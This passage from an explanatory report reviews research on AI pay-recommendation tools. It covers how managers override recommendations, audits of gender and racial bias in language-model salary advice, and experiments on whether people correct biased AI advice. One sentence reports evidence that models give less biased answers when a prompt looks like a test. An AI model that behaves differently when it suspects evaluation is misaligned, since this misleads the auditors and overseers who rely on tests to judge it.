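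The third experiment is therefore the fairest test of the merit claim, and its result is weaker than those of the other two. The man's advantage under the merit claim is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two lists could be (p = 0.16). Together, the three experiments are good evidence that a promise of merit and a reminder of discretion lead to different bonuses, but weaker evidence that a promise of merit creates bias where there would otherwise be none.

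Castilla found a similar pattern in a real company. MIT Sloan's *What is a meritocracy paradox?* reports that women, immigrants and members of racially disadvantaged groups there received smaller merit bonuses than white men with the same job, supervisor and performance score. But the study covered the company only after it introduced merit pay, so it cannot show whether merit pay caused the difference.

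Castilla and Benard suggest that the merit claim made participants feel unbiased, and that people who feel unbiased watch their own judgment less, but they did not test this explanation. Participants who read the claim rated the company as fairer, but had no more faith in its evaluation process or in the supervisor who wrote the reviews. The claim therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making people trust the scores.

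Calling a pay tool objective might affect managers in the same way, but this is an inference from an experiment without a tool. Participants had no recommended figure to obey, and the bias entered through the part of the decision left to them. With a pay tool, that part is the choice to override its figure. If the inference is right, the harm may come from overrides rather than blind obedience, because managers who hear that the system guarantees fairness might feel freer to raise the figures of people they favour.

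### What an override costs the manager

The simplest reason is that rejecting a figure takes effort, which Beck and colleagues varied directly. Half their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% versus 66%) and no different once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect on performance.

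IBM's reported requirement that managers justify departures from the system's figure could discourage both careless and good overrides in pay decisions. Whether employees benefit would depend on how often the tool is wrong and which managers are deterred from overriding it. A manager who wants to help a friend may be more willing to write the justification than one who has noticed a small error in a quiet employee's raise.

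In a theoretical paper, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider recommendations that change what people want as well as what they believe. If departing from a recommendation could lead to an audit, for example, the recommended option becomes a reference point, and moving away from it feels like a loss. People then respond to the recommendation more than its information justifies.

If justifying an override is equally unpleasant whatever the size of the change, pay records should show small errors left in place and large ones fully corrected. Suppose a manager thinks that 3% is the right raise, and that justifying an override is as unpleasant as leaving the raise half a point off. The manager will approve any figure from 2.5% to 3.5% but will replace a recommendation of 2% with 3%. A manager who partly believes the tool would instead move from 3% to perhaps 2.6% after seeing the 2%.

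Managers at the technology firm fit the second pattern better, since the figures seem to have influenced them but they rarely copied one exactly. The figures were probably easy to override, so their influence must have come mostly from something other than the difficulty of overriding them. An employer that requires a written reason for each override should expect more exact matches.

An override can also cost money. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers saw an AI's recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgment. Other participants, acting as their managers, then set their bonuses. These managers saw all of the AI's recommendations, only one or none. (In a pay review, the decision-maker corresponds to the manager who sets raises, and the person paying the bonus to that manager's own boss.)

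ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a press release about the experiment, reports that decision-makers who went against the AI's advice received smaller bonuses, even when their own judgment led to a better result. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a summary of the same research, adds that the penalty was especially likely when the decision ended badly. The accounts are compatible if bosses penalise overrides in general, and especially failed ones. Neither gives the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

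Even a sensible decision-maker would follow bad advice under such a system. Suppose that, given what someone knows, their own choice has a 60% chance of being right and the AI's has a 40% chance. Their boss pays them $100 if they follow the AI and it is right, and $80 if they follow it and it is wrong. If they override the AI, they get $90 for being right and $40 for being wrong. They would earn $88 on average by following the AI and $70 by overriding it, so they do better by following it even if they know it is probably wrong.

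Almog cites evidence of a similar incentive in courts, where algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame for visible mistakes. A manager whose employee resigns after a 2% raise is also less exposed to blame if the system recommended that figure.

### When following the machine looks bad

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". They chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would score their work, and the scores would help decide who was invited back at double the pay.

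Almog randomly varied whether the specialist saw only the workers' accuracy or also how often they switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched on 30.5% of the images when the specialist saw only accuracy. When the specialist could also see their switching, they switched on 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They did not get better at choosing which recommendations to reject, and their results looked much like those of people who had discarded some of the AI's answers at random.

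All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurately they would do the same task, again with the AI's help. They still expected a penalty for relying on it, and they may have been right. When 93 of them later scored other workers' records, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. Adopting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did, although the scorers' own earnings depended only on accuracy.

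In Almog's 2025 experiment, 220 people did the same kind of task, knowing that a short video call would follow. Those who expected the caller to review their use of AI switched to its answers 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, even though the caller's opinion could not affect their pay. These experiments varied who was watching, but not the AI's authority. They show that people may reject a system's advice because of how accepting it would look to others, even when they have good reason to trust it.

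Evaluators therefore seem to penalise people both for ignoring an AI and for following it. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, likewise finds that people rely on AI both too little and too much, and stresses the role of institutions and of the information people have. The difference here may depend on what the evaluator sees. Almog's workers gave their answer before the AI gave its own, so following it meant visibly abandoning their judgment. The specialist saw only a total and wanted to know who was worth hiring again. In the bonus experiment, a boss who saw the recommendation could tell which decision had ignored it and blame that decision for a bad result.

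A researcher could test this explanation fairly easily by keeping the task the same and randomly varying what evaluators are told. Some would see how often people gave up their own answers, and others would see how often people overrode the AI's. Within each group, only some would be told the results.

If managers accept a system's figure to protect their reputations, the layout of the pay form will affect which reputation they worry about. Most pay software shows the recommended figure from the start, so it records overrides but not changes of mind, and approving the figure is the safer choice. When managers have to propose a raise before they see the system's figure, the software also records who changed their proposal to match it, and some managers may stick to a poor first estimate to look decisive.

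A manager who fears looking reckless for overriding the system, or unnecessary for always agreeing with it, could override a few minor figures and approve the contentious ones. The employer would see a reasonable override rate, even though the figures that most needed a second opinion were approved unchanged.

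## How unfair are the pay figures that AI systems produce?

Language models usually suggest a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same record. When researchers asked as an employer, the overall gap was mostly under 3%. When they asked as a job candidate, the gap varied more, and in one study a model's suggestions were almost $16,000 lower for women on average. These audits tested general-purpose models. Pay software built on an employer's own records can produce unfair figures in other ways.

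### How equal records lead to unequal figures

Many pay models learn from what the employer has paid before. If the employer paid women less than men for the same work, a model with gender as an input will predict less for women, and its predictions will fit the records well. The wage-suggestion model on the job platform described earlier had this kind of input.

Removing gender from the data solves only part of the problem, because other facts can stand in for it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women do the same job equally well, and their employer pays the men $80,000 and the women $76,000. Half the women have taken a career break and none of the men have, but the breaks made no difference to anyone's pay. A model trained on these salaries, with career breaks in the data but not gender, will suggest the average for each group it can distinguish, which is $76,000 for people who took a break and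 about $78,670 for everyone else. Women then get about $77,330 on average and men get about $78,670, so a third of the original gap remains. The model also suggests lower pay for people who took career breaks, although the employer never penalised them for it. If the breaks were removed from the data too, the model would suggest $78,000 for everyone.

A market median gives everyone in a job the same figure, so it can narrow pay gaps within that job, as it did on Hired.com. But it preserves gaps between jobs. If employers underpay a job done mostly by women, its median will be low, and an employer that follows the median will keep pay for that job low. As a result, two people doing comparable work under different titles may get different figures.

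A tool meant to prevent resignations, such as IBM's Proactive Retention, can be unfair even when its predictions are accurate. Someone who can't easily leave, perhaps because of a partner's job or a work visa, gets a smaller recommended raise than an equally good colleague with an outside offer. Because the predictions are already correct, the employer would have to change what the model predicts rather than improve its data.

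### What models tell job candidates

Some audits test the advice that language models give to job candidates. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The prompts covered five fields at junior and senior level. They described the candidate only by sex, ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or migration status (expatriate, migrant or refugee), and gave no qualifications. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times.

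The models often suggested lower pay for women, for Black and Hispanic candidates and for refugees. Of 400 comparisons between two descriptions, 111 (28%) showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Only 40 of the 400 compared men with women. The researchers then combined the descriptions with the highest average suggestions into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The models suggested significantly more for the "male Asian expatriate" than for the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. These counts don't measure how large the gaps were.

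The best-known example of this research shows a much larger gap. *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (The Next Web, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's o3 model told a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000. The article credits screenshots of the answers to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's authors, but the paper did not include o3. This is a single pair of answers, and a model's answer can change from one run to the next. A blogger who tried the prompt on o3 once for each sex got a higher figure for the woman (Birchtree, *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*).

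*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a Harvard and MIT study, used newer models and far more queries. In the first part, 6,000 open-ended prompts stated the candidate's gender, and suggestions for men were $2,408 higher on average. Another 80,000 prompts, divided equally among four models, signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models still suggested more for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. The average across all four was $5,820, but the researchers put little weight on it because the models differed so much.

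The models also gave men more room to negotiate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended salary ranges that were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women.

Each model then ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Remote work, parental leave and flexible hours ranked higher for women, while company shares, relocation assistance, severance pay and salary increases ranked higher for men. The odds of remote work being given a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women. These differences closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly each term is associated with being a caregiver or a breadwinner.

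Born and colleagues dispute the defence that the models were predicting what women and men want on average. They argue that because the prompts did not mention children or preferences, the models were applying a group average to individuals. The defence is also weak for the salary figures, since few people would choose less money for the same job on the same terms.

Employers may find differences in terms other than salary harder to notice. Wilson (2026) warns in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* that pay-equity reviews can miss these terms. If men negotiate for shares and women for remote work, an adjusted pay gap based only on salaries will leave out the value of the shares.

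Biased advice to candidates could affect pay even if the employer's own tool is fair. On Hired.com, employers' bids stayed close to what candidates asked for. Born and colleagues did not test whether candidates follow a model's advice.

### What models tell employers

Pay gaps have generally been smaller in audits where the model advises the employer, a setup closer to a manager's pay decision. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to act as a hiring manager and recommend salaries in 28 occupations. They removed signs of gender from real biographies and paired each biography with 320 first names. Within an occupation, the recommended salaries were up to 1.8% lower for women's names than for men's, and they differed by up to 5% between combinations of race and gender.

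The gaps were larger when the prompt included only a name and an occupation. In the occupations where Llama 3's figures for women and men clearly differed, the average gap was 3.75% without a biography and 1.17% with one. A manager who types a one-line question into a chatbot may therefore get a more biased figure than one who pastes in the employee's record.

Nghiem and colleagues note that American women's and men's median earnings differ by about 13% on average across 16 of these occupations, a much larger gap than the models produced. But this comparison makes the models look fairer than they are, because the American data include people with different experience and qualifications, while the models were suggesting pay for identical biographies.

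A model can favour women in hiring and still suggest lower pay for them. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2023 and early 2024 the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women and usually rated them as more qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. The overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, although it reached 11 cents for one model's offers to consultants. Telling the models to be fair or to give reasons did not reliably reduce the bias. Employers therefore can't assume that a tool that passes a bias test on hiring or ratings will also suggest fair pay.

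*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed employer-side audit. It used male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and then as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The table shows how much higher the estimates were for the male versions.

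| Model | Recruiter, whole profile | Senior expert, whole profile | Recruiter, told to use only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) | $2,297 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) | $1,774 (2.2%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) | $3,486 (4.5%) |
| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) | $1,009 (1.3%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) | $4,846 (4.3%) |

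Describing the model as a trained expert narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. A gap of 2% is most of a year's raise at a firm that budgets 2.5% for raises.

Race had less consistent effects. Keita and colleagues compared racial groups within each gender and found significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons for GPT-3.5 as a recruiter, but in none for Llama. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, candidates with Black men's names got higher offers than those with White men's names in 16 occupations and lower offers in only one or two, depending on the model.

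### Would hiding the name help?

An employer could remove names and pronouns from a résumé before asking an AI system for a pay figure. Keita and colleagues tested how much this might help by swapping names and pronouns separately from descriptive words on 300 résumés. In the recruiter role, a man's name and pronouns raised the salary by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models but made no clear difference in GPT-4o-mini. In the senior expert role, they clearly raised it only in Llama. Descriptive words associated with men raised the salary in every model and in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

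Hiding names would therefore leave much of the gap in place if people describe women and men differently. Some of the wording effect may not be bias. The male versions might mention a "technical lead" and the female versions a "people manager", and an employer could have a reason to pay those roles differently. But if a manager calls one employee decisive and another empathetic for the same work, a model that reads their reviews may recommend different pay because of the adjectives.

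Giving the model a relevant number can also reduce its reliance on names. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in 14 situations, including making a job offer to a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. Names associated with Black women led to the worst results overall. Adding a number removed the differences between names in most situations. For job offers, that number was the candidate's previous salary. But if a woman's last employer underpaid her, a model that bases its offer on her old salary can repeat the underpayment even if her name has no effect.

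### How far the results apply to current tools

Gender sometimes has little effect on the pay figure a model recommends. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) posed as either the employee or the employer and asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening salary offer for a graduate joining Google. When GPT-4 Turbo advised the employer, its average offers for "he" and "she" differed by $132, which could be chance. When it advised the employee, they differed by $1,324. But it recommended $22,907 more on average to employees than to employers, and the version of ChatGPT also mattered more than gender. Two managers who use different chatbots could therefore pay equal employees differently without favouring any group, and an adjusted pay gap would not reveal the difference.

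How unfair the figures are also depends on the type of task. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented workers in 41 occupations and based their salaries largely on occupation rather than gender. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate money, reviews earlier audits and finds that they contradict one another even for the same models. It also cites evidence that models give less biased answers when a prompt looks like a test, so audits could understate the bias that managers encounter.

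The employer-side audits are also dated. The newest models they tested are from the generation of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even though Keita and colleagues published their audit in November 2026. Born and colleagues tested later models, but only on advice to candidates. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Comparing the studies can't show whether newer models are fairer, because they used different prompts, jobs and ways of signalling gender.

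The researchers also didn't test the pay tools that employers buy or build. Keita and colleagues' prompts, for example, named no employer, vacancy or budget. A tool that is given the salary band has less room for extreme suggestions, but a 2% difference between two equal employees would fit easily inside most bands.

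## Do people correct an unfair recommendation?

People seldom fully correct an unfair recommendation, but experiments differ on how much of the unfairness remains in their decisions. Americans who screened résumés online reproduced an AI's racial preferences almost exactly. Professionals in Italy and Germany barely followed an AI's recommendations, whether the AI was discriminatory or fair. In a third study, showing evaluators an AI's scores seems to have made their own scores for women and men more equal. All three studies concern hiring or lending, so applying them to pay requires some idea of how a system's bias combines with a manager's.

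### Combining two gaps

Suppose a system would pay men a certain percentage more than women with equal records, and managers working alone would pay men a different percentage more. If managers give the system's figure the same weight for every employee, the gap in final pay is a weighted average of the two:

final gap = w × system's gap + (1 − w) × managers' own gap

Here w is the weight of advice.

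If the system's gap is 10%, the managers' own gap is 4% and the weight managers give the system (w) is 0.6, the final gap is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4%, or 7.6%, nearly double what the managers would have produced alone. If the system's gap is only 1%, the same managers end up with a gap of 2.2%, about half their own. Raising w to 0.9 gives 9.4% in the first case and 1.3% in the second. Deference therefore hurts women when the system's gap is larger than the managers' and helps them when it is smaller. Most audits of models advising employers found gaps under 3%, and a tool like that could narrow the pay gap at one firm and widen it at another, depending on the managers' own gap.

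The two gaps can also run in opposite directions. If the system favours men by 4%, managers favour women by 6% and w is 0.6, the final gap is zero.

The model does not hold under selective adherence, because the weight then depends on who the employee is. In the following example, four people have equal records, and the manager uses the higher of the two figures for each man and the lower for each woman.

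| Employee | System's figure | Manager's first figure | Final salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | $82,000 | $78,000 | $82,000 |
| Second man | $78,000 | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| First woman | $82,000 | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Second woman | $78,000 | $82,000 | $78,000 |

The system's figures average $80,000 for both men and women, and so do the manager's first figures. The average weight is 0.5 for both groups, because the manager adopts one of the system's figures in each group and ignores the other. The formula therefore predicts no gap, but the men end up with $4,000 more than the women. This gap comes entirely from the manager's choice of when to follow the system, so an employer that tested the system and the manager's unaided judgment separately would find nothing wrong with either.

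Managers are more willing to use high ratings than low ones, which would have a similar effect if they were more lenient with some groups than with others.

### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The largest test on working professionals is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

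The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI models on these results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the discriminatory ones used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

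About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a discriminatory one. The researchers told AI users which model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so these users could see that it graded "male" higher than "female". Few people reviewing an unfair pay recommendation at work would have such clear evidence that it was unfair.

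The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

The 55% adherence rate explains why summaries of the study seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), published by the Commission unit behind the research, reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) gives as its main finding that they were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the AI was fair. That finding compares the two AIs but doesn't show how often people followed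 either. Someone who ignored the AI and picked at random would agree with it 50% of the time, so a rate of 55% means the professionals had moved only a tenth of the way from no influence to complete obedience.

The influence was small, but a better grade still made an applicant more likely to succeed after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this preference. The discriminatory AI also shifted choices towards men, and it made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

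It is less clear whether the discriminatory AI shifted choices far enough to put women at a disadvantage overall. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that it did, but in their detailed results they report only a smaller disadvantage for men. The discrepancy may arise because the AI affected male and female professionals differently. It turned male professionals' preference for female applicants into a preference for male ones, but had a weaker effect on female professionals.

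The professionals' own biases also affected their choices. Before seeing any applicants, they stated which characteristics they preferred and how much each mattered. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who stated a stronger preference for a group chose its members more often, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. For example, German professionals remained biased against Italians when they used the fair AI.

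*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concluded that the professionals in the experiment showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The earnings support this. In hiring, the discriminatory AI's choices would have averaged about 65 correct sums, against 60 for the people its users chose. The fair AI's choices would have averaged 61. The professionals rejected both AIs equally often, so they can't have been objecting mainly to the discrimination.

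The researchers also write that the professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their preferences did still matter, but this is weak evidence of selective adherence. If people had used the AI's advice mainly to support what they already wanted, their preferences should have mattered more with an AI than without one. The results look more like the simple model, in which people give the AI's advice a small weight and rely mostly on their own judgment.

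People may also leave an unfair recommendation uncorrected because they put their employer's policy first. In interviews with 13 of the participants, several said they would do this even if the policy conflicted with their own sense of fairness. One bank employee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether its advice had been right.

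Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't explain the choices of 1,411 people, and people's accounts of their own decisions may be unreliable. In the main experiment, those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. But the interviews suggest that a manager who notices that a recommended raise is unfair may still approve it, assuming the recommendation reflects what the company wants.

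### Résumé screeners who copied the AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found far more deference. They asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants saw five candidates and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. These four had men's names and work histories of similar quality, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated race.

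Participants made their first choice without help. They then saw recommendations they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had set the preferences. For the "moderate" bias, the researchers copied the average preferences of three language models they had tested on the same task. For the "severe" bias, the recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

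The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. Participants picked three people, and the analysis left out those who chose the unqualified candidate, so every selection included one or two White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
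| None | n/a | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no clear racial preference of their own, but they reproduced almost all of the AI's moderate bias and most of its severe bias. They followed the AI whichever group it favored. In low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and food preparer, they chose two White candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates.

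The 90% figure makes the AI's effect on candidates' chances look larger than it was, because even participants who followed the AI completely had to pick one person it had not recommended. Without AI, each of the four qualified candidates had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI was severely biased in favour of White candidates, their chance rose to about 95% and the others' fell to about 55%. That is still a very large change for people with equally good résumés.

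People who thought poorly of the AI were still influenced by it. Participants who called its recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose two White candidates for a high-status job when it recommended only the other candidates. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact number deserves little weight.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit-association test first helped. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to see whether they associate White people with high status more readily than they do other groups. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it before screening résumés were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was that participants were less likely to favour them for low-status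 jobs, by a similar amount.

The order of the tasks affected high-status and low-status jobs differently overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have shifted choices in general rather than made people more resistant to a biased AI. Employers would therefore have little reason to expect that giving managers such a test before a pay review would help them catch unfair figures.

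Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI when the European professionals did not. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so the AI's recommendation could decide between them. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just written down what they valued. The professionals also knew whether their AI could discriminate, whereas Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. Most of the online participants also had little or no experience of hiring.

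The online participants also had almost no chance to notice the bias. Each saw severe bias in only one selection, and an AI could recommend two White candidates for one job because of their qualifications. All four candidates were suitable, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the people chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the AI strongly influenced participants, but not that they ignored clear evidence of an error. Bias in a pay tool could be similarly hard to notice, because it may appear only when someone compares hundreds of raises.

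### When the AI is fairer than the evaluators

Deference can also make decisions fairer. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job in the United States, then recruited 507 people who worked in technology, most with hiring experience, to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. Each evaluator rated two women and two men, knowing that the ratings would help decide who moved on to the next stage.

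All the evaluators saw the applicants' interview answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, which usually revealed gender. A second group saw the names and a score from a commercial AI tool that had assessed the same answers. A third group saw neither names nor AI scores.

| What evaluators saw | How much higher they rated men |
|---|---|
| Names, no AI score | 2.9 points |
| Names and AI score | 1.1 points |
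| No names, no AI score | 0.2 points, in women's or men's favour |

Only the first row has a statistically clear gap, with men averaging 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when evaluators could not see names, so it probably came from knowing the applicants' gender rather than from the quality of their answers. The difference in the last row is too small for its direction to matter.

The AI's average score was slightly higher for women (32) than for men (30), though this difference could be chance. Evaluators who saw these scores gave much lower ratings overall. Their average was 56, compared with 73 in the group that saw only names and 31 for the AI, so they had moved about 40% of the way towards the AI. With w at 0.4, an AI gap of −2 points and a human gap of 2.9 points, the model predicts a final gap of about 0.9 points, compared with an actual gap of 1.1.

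The close match may be partly luck. The fall in the average gap from 2.9 to 1.1 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so the averages don't show that the gap closed. The evidence is stronger near the top of the scale, where employers choose whom to hire. At the 90th percentile, seeing the AI's scores shifted the gap by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

Most of the change came from evaluators who believed that men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI's scores, but only 0.6 points lower with them. Evaluators without this belief showed no clear gap with or without the AI's scores. The AI seems to have helped most where people's own judgment was least fair, as the model would predict.

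However, the evaluators were still biased against women. Only 8% of their ratings were within five points of the AI's score, and they were 6 percentage points more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his. An employer that examined only the AI's scores would have missed this bias.

Avery and colleagues estimated that the AI would need a 25% bias against women before it left them worse off than having no AI, and even then the harm appeared only among the very highest-rated applicants. But this estimate includes a separate benefit, since women were more likely to complete their applications when they expected an AI to assess them. It also assumes that evaluators would trust a biased AI as much as an unbiased one.

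A pay tool is used on existing employees, so it can't benefit from a change in who applies. Without that benefit, it takes much less AI bias to widen the gap. In the gap model, an AI that scored women 2.9 points below men would leave these evaluators' gap unchanged, and a larger shortfall would widen it.

### Why removing gender may not be enough

Removing gender or race from an algorithm's data, as employers often do to make it fair, may not make the final decision fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model in which a biased person sees a prediction and then decides. In this model, leaving the protected trait out of the prediction can fail to reduce the gap between groups, or even increase it.

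When a tool ignores a trait such as gender, the person using it still knows the trait and may adjust for it. Suppose two consultants, Maya and Leo, have equal records, and a tool that ignores gender predicts that each will bring in $100,000. Their manager wrongly believes that women bring in 6% less than their records suggest. Since the tool didn't use gender, the manager lowers Maya's figure to $94,000 to account for it. Now suppose the tool did use gender and it made no difference to the predictions. Both figures would still be $100,000, but a manager who knew how the tool worked would have less reason to lower Maya's.

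Gillis and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. The result depends on the task and on what people believe. The argument for using gender applies when the data are sound and the person's beliefs are the problem, so it would not justify adding gender to a model trained on unfair salaries.

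A fair tool could also help a biased person discriminate more consistently. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who prefers men and will hire a woman only if her work is at least two points better. If the woman would score 7 and the man 6, an employer with a perfectly accurate tool sees the one-point difference and hires the man. Without the tool, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

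Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. The professionals' stated preferences mattered no more with an AI than without one. But the professionals hardly used the AI, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens when people take accurate advice seriously.

In the study by Avery and colleagues, hiding names from the evaluators worked at least as well as showing them the AI's scores. Employers can't do the same for raises, because managers know their subordinates. Even if an employer hides gender from the algorithm, the manager who adjusts the algorithm's figure still knows it.

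### From choosing people to setting amounts

These experiments might overstate or understate the effect on pay, because they involve choosing between people. A small bias in an AI's recommendation can decide who gets a job when two candidates are almost equal, but it changes nothing when one is clearly better. In pay decisions, a small bias can affect everyone. Suppose a tool recommends 2% too little for every woman on a salary of $80,000, and managers give its recommendation a weight of 0.6. Each woman would lose $960 a year, even if the same bias would never have changed a hiring decision.

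The AI's scores had their clearest effect on the gender gap among the highest-rated applicants, who matter most to an employer with one vacancy. But a pay review covers the whole staff, so the average gap matters more, and the evidence of an effect on that gap was weaker.

The participants also judged strangers, most of them only once. A manager who has worked with someone for years may recognise that a figure is too low, but may also have favourites to protect. The salary-review experiment involved real managers and real raises, but its guidance was designed to reduce unfairness, so it could not show whether managers would correct an unfair figure.

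Finally, a manager can partly correct a recommended amount, which isn't possible with a choice between two people. Suppose a tool recommends a 5% raise for a man and a 2% raise for a woman with an equal record and salary. Her manager thinks 2% looks low and enters 3%. The payroll system records an override in her favour, but two-thirds of the difference between the raises remains.

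## How do employees judge pay that an algorithm helped to set?

People sometimes accept a low rating or a lost bonus more readily from an AI than from a person, even though many dislike the idea of an AI judging them. Their reactions matter because an employee's complaint is one of the few checks on a figure that the manager did not examine. If a tool recommends a 2% raise because it missed the second team an employee took on, that employee is the most likely to notice.

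Whether employees complain about pay depends on perceived fairness, meaning how fairly they feel their employer has treated them. Most can't judge whether the amounts are fair because they see only their own raise. Someone who trusts the process may accept 2% while an equally deserving colleague gets 4%, and someone else may resent a generous raise. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that pay is fair.

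### Lower pay without protest

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The 382 workers already played the game. In each of three ten-minute rounds, they tried to make an iron pickaxe, and a manager then rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced. These ratings paid 0, 20 and 50 cents respectively. The workers had rated their own skill on the same scale beforehand.

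| Who rated the workers | Number of workers | Label on the manager | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled player | 94 | Human | 29 cents |
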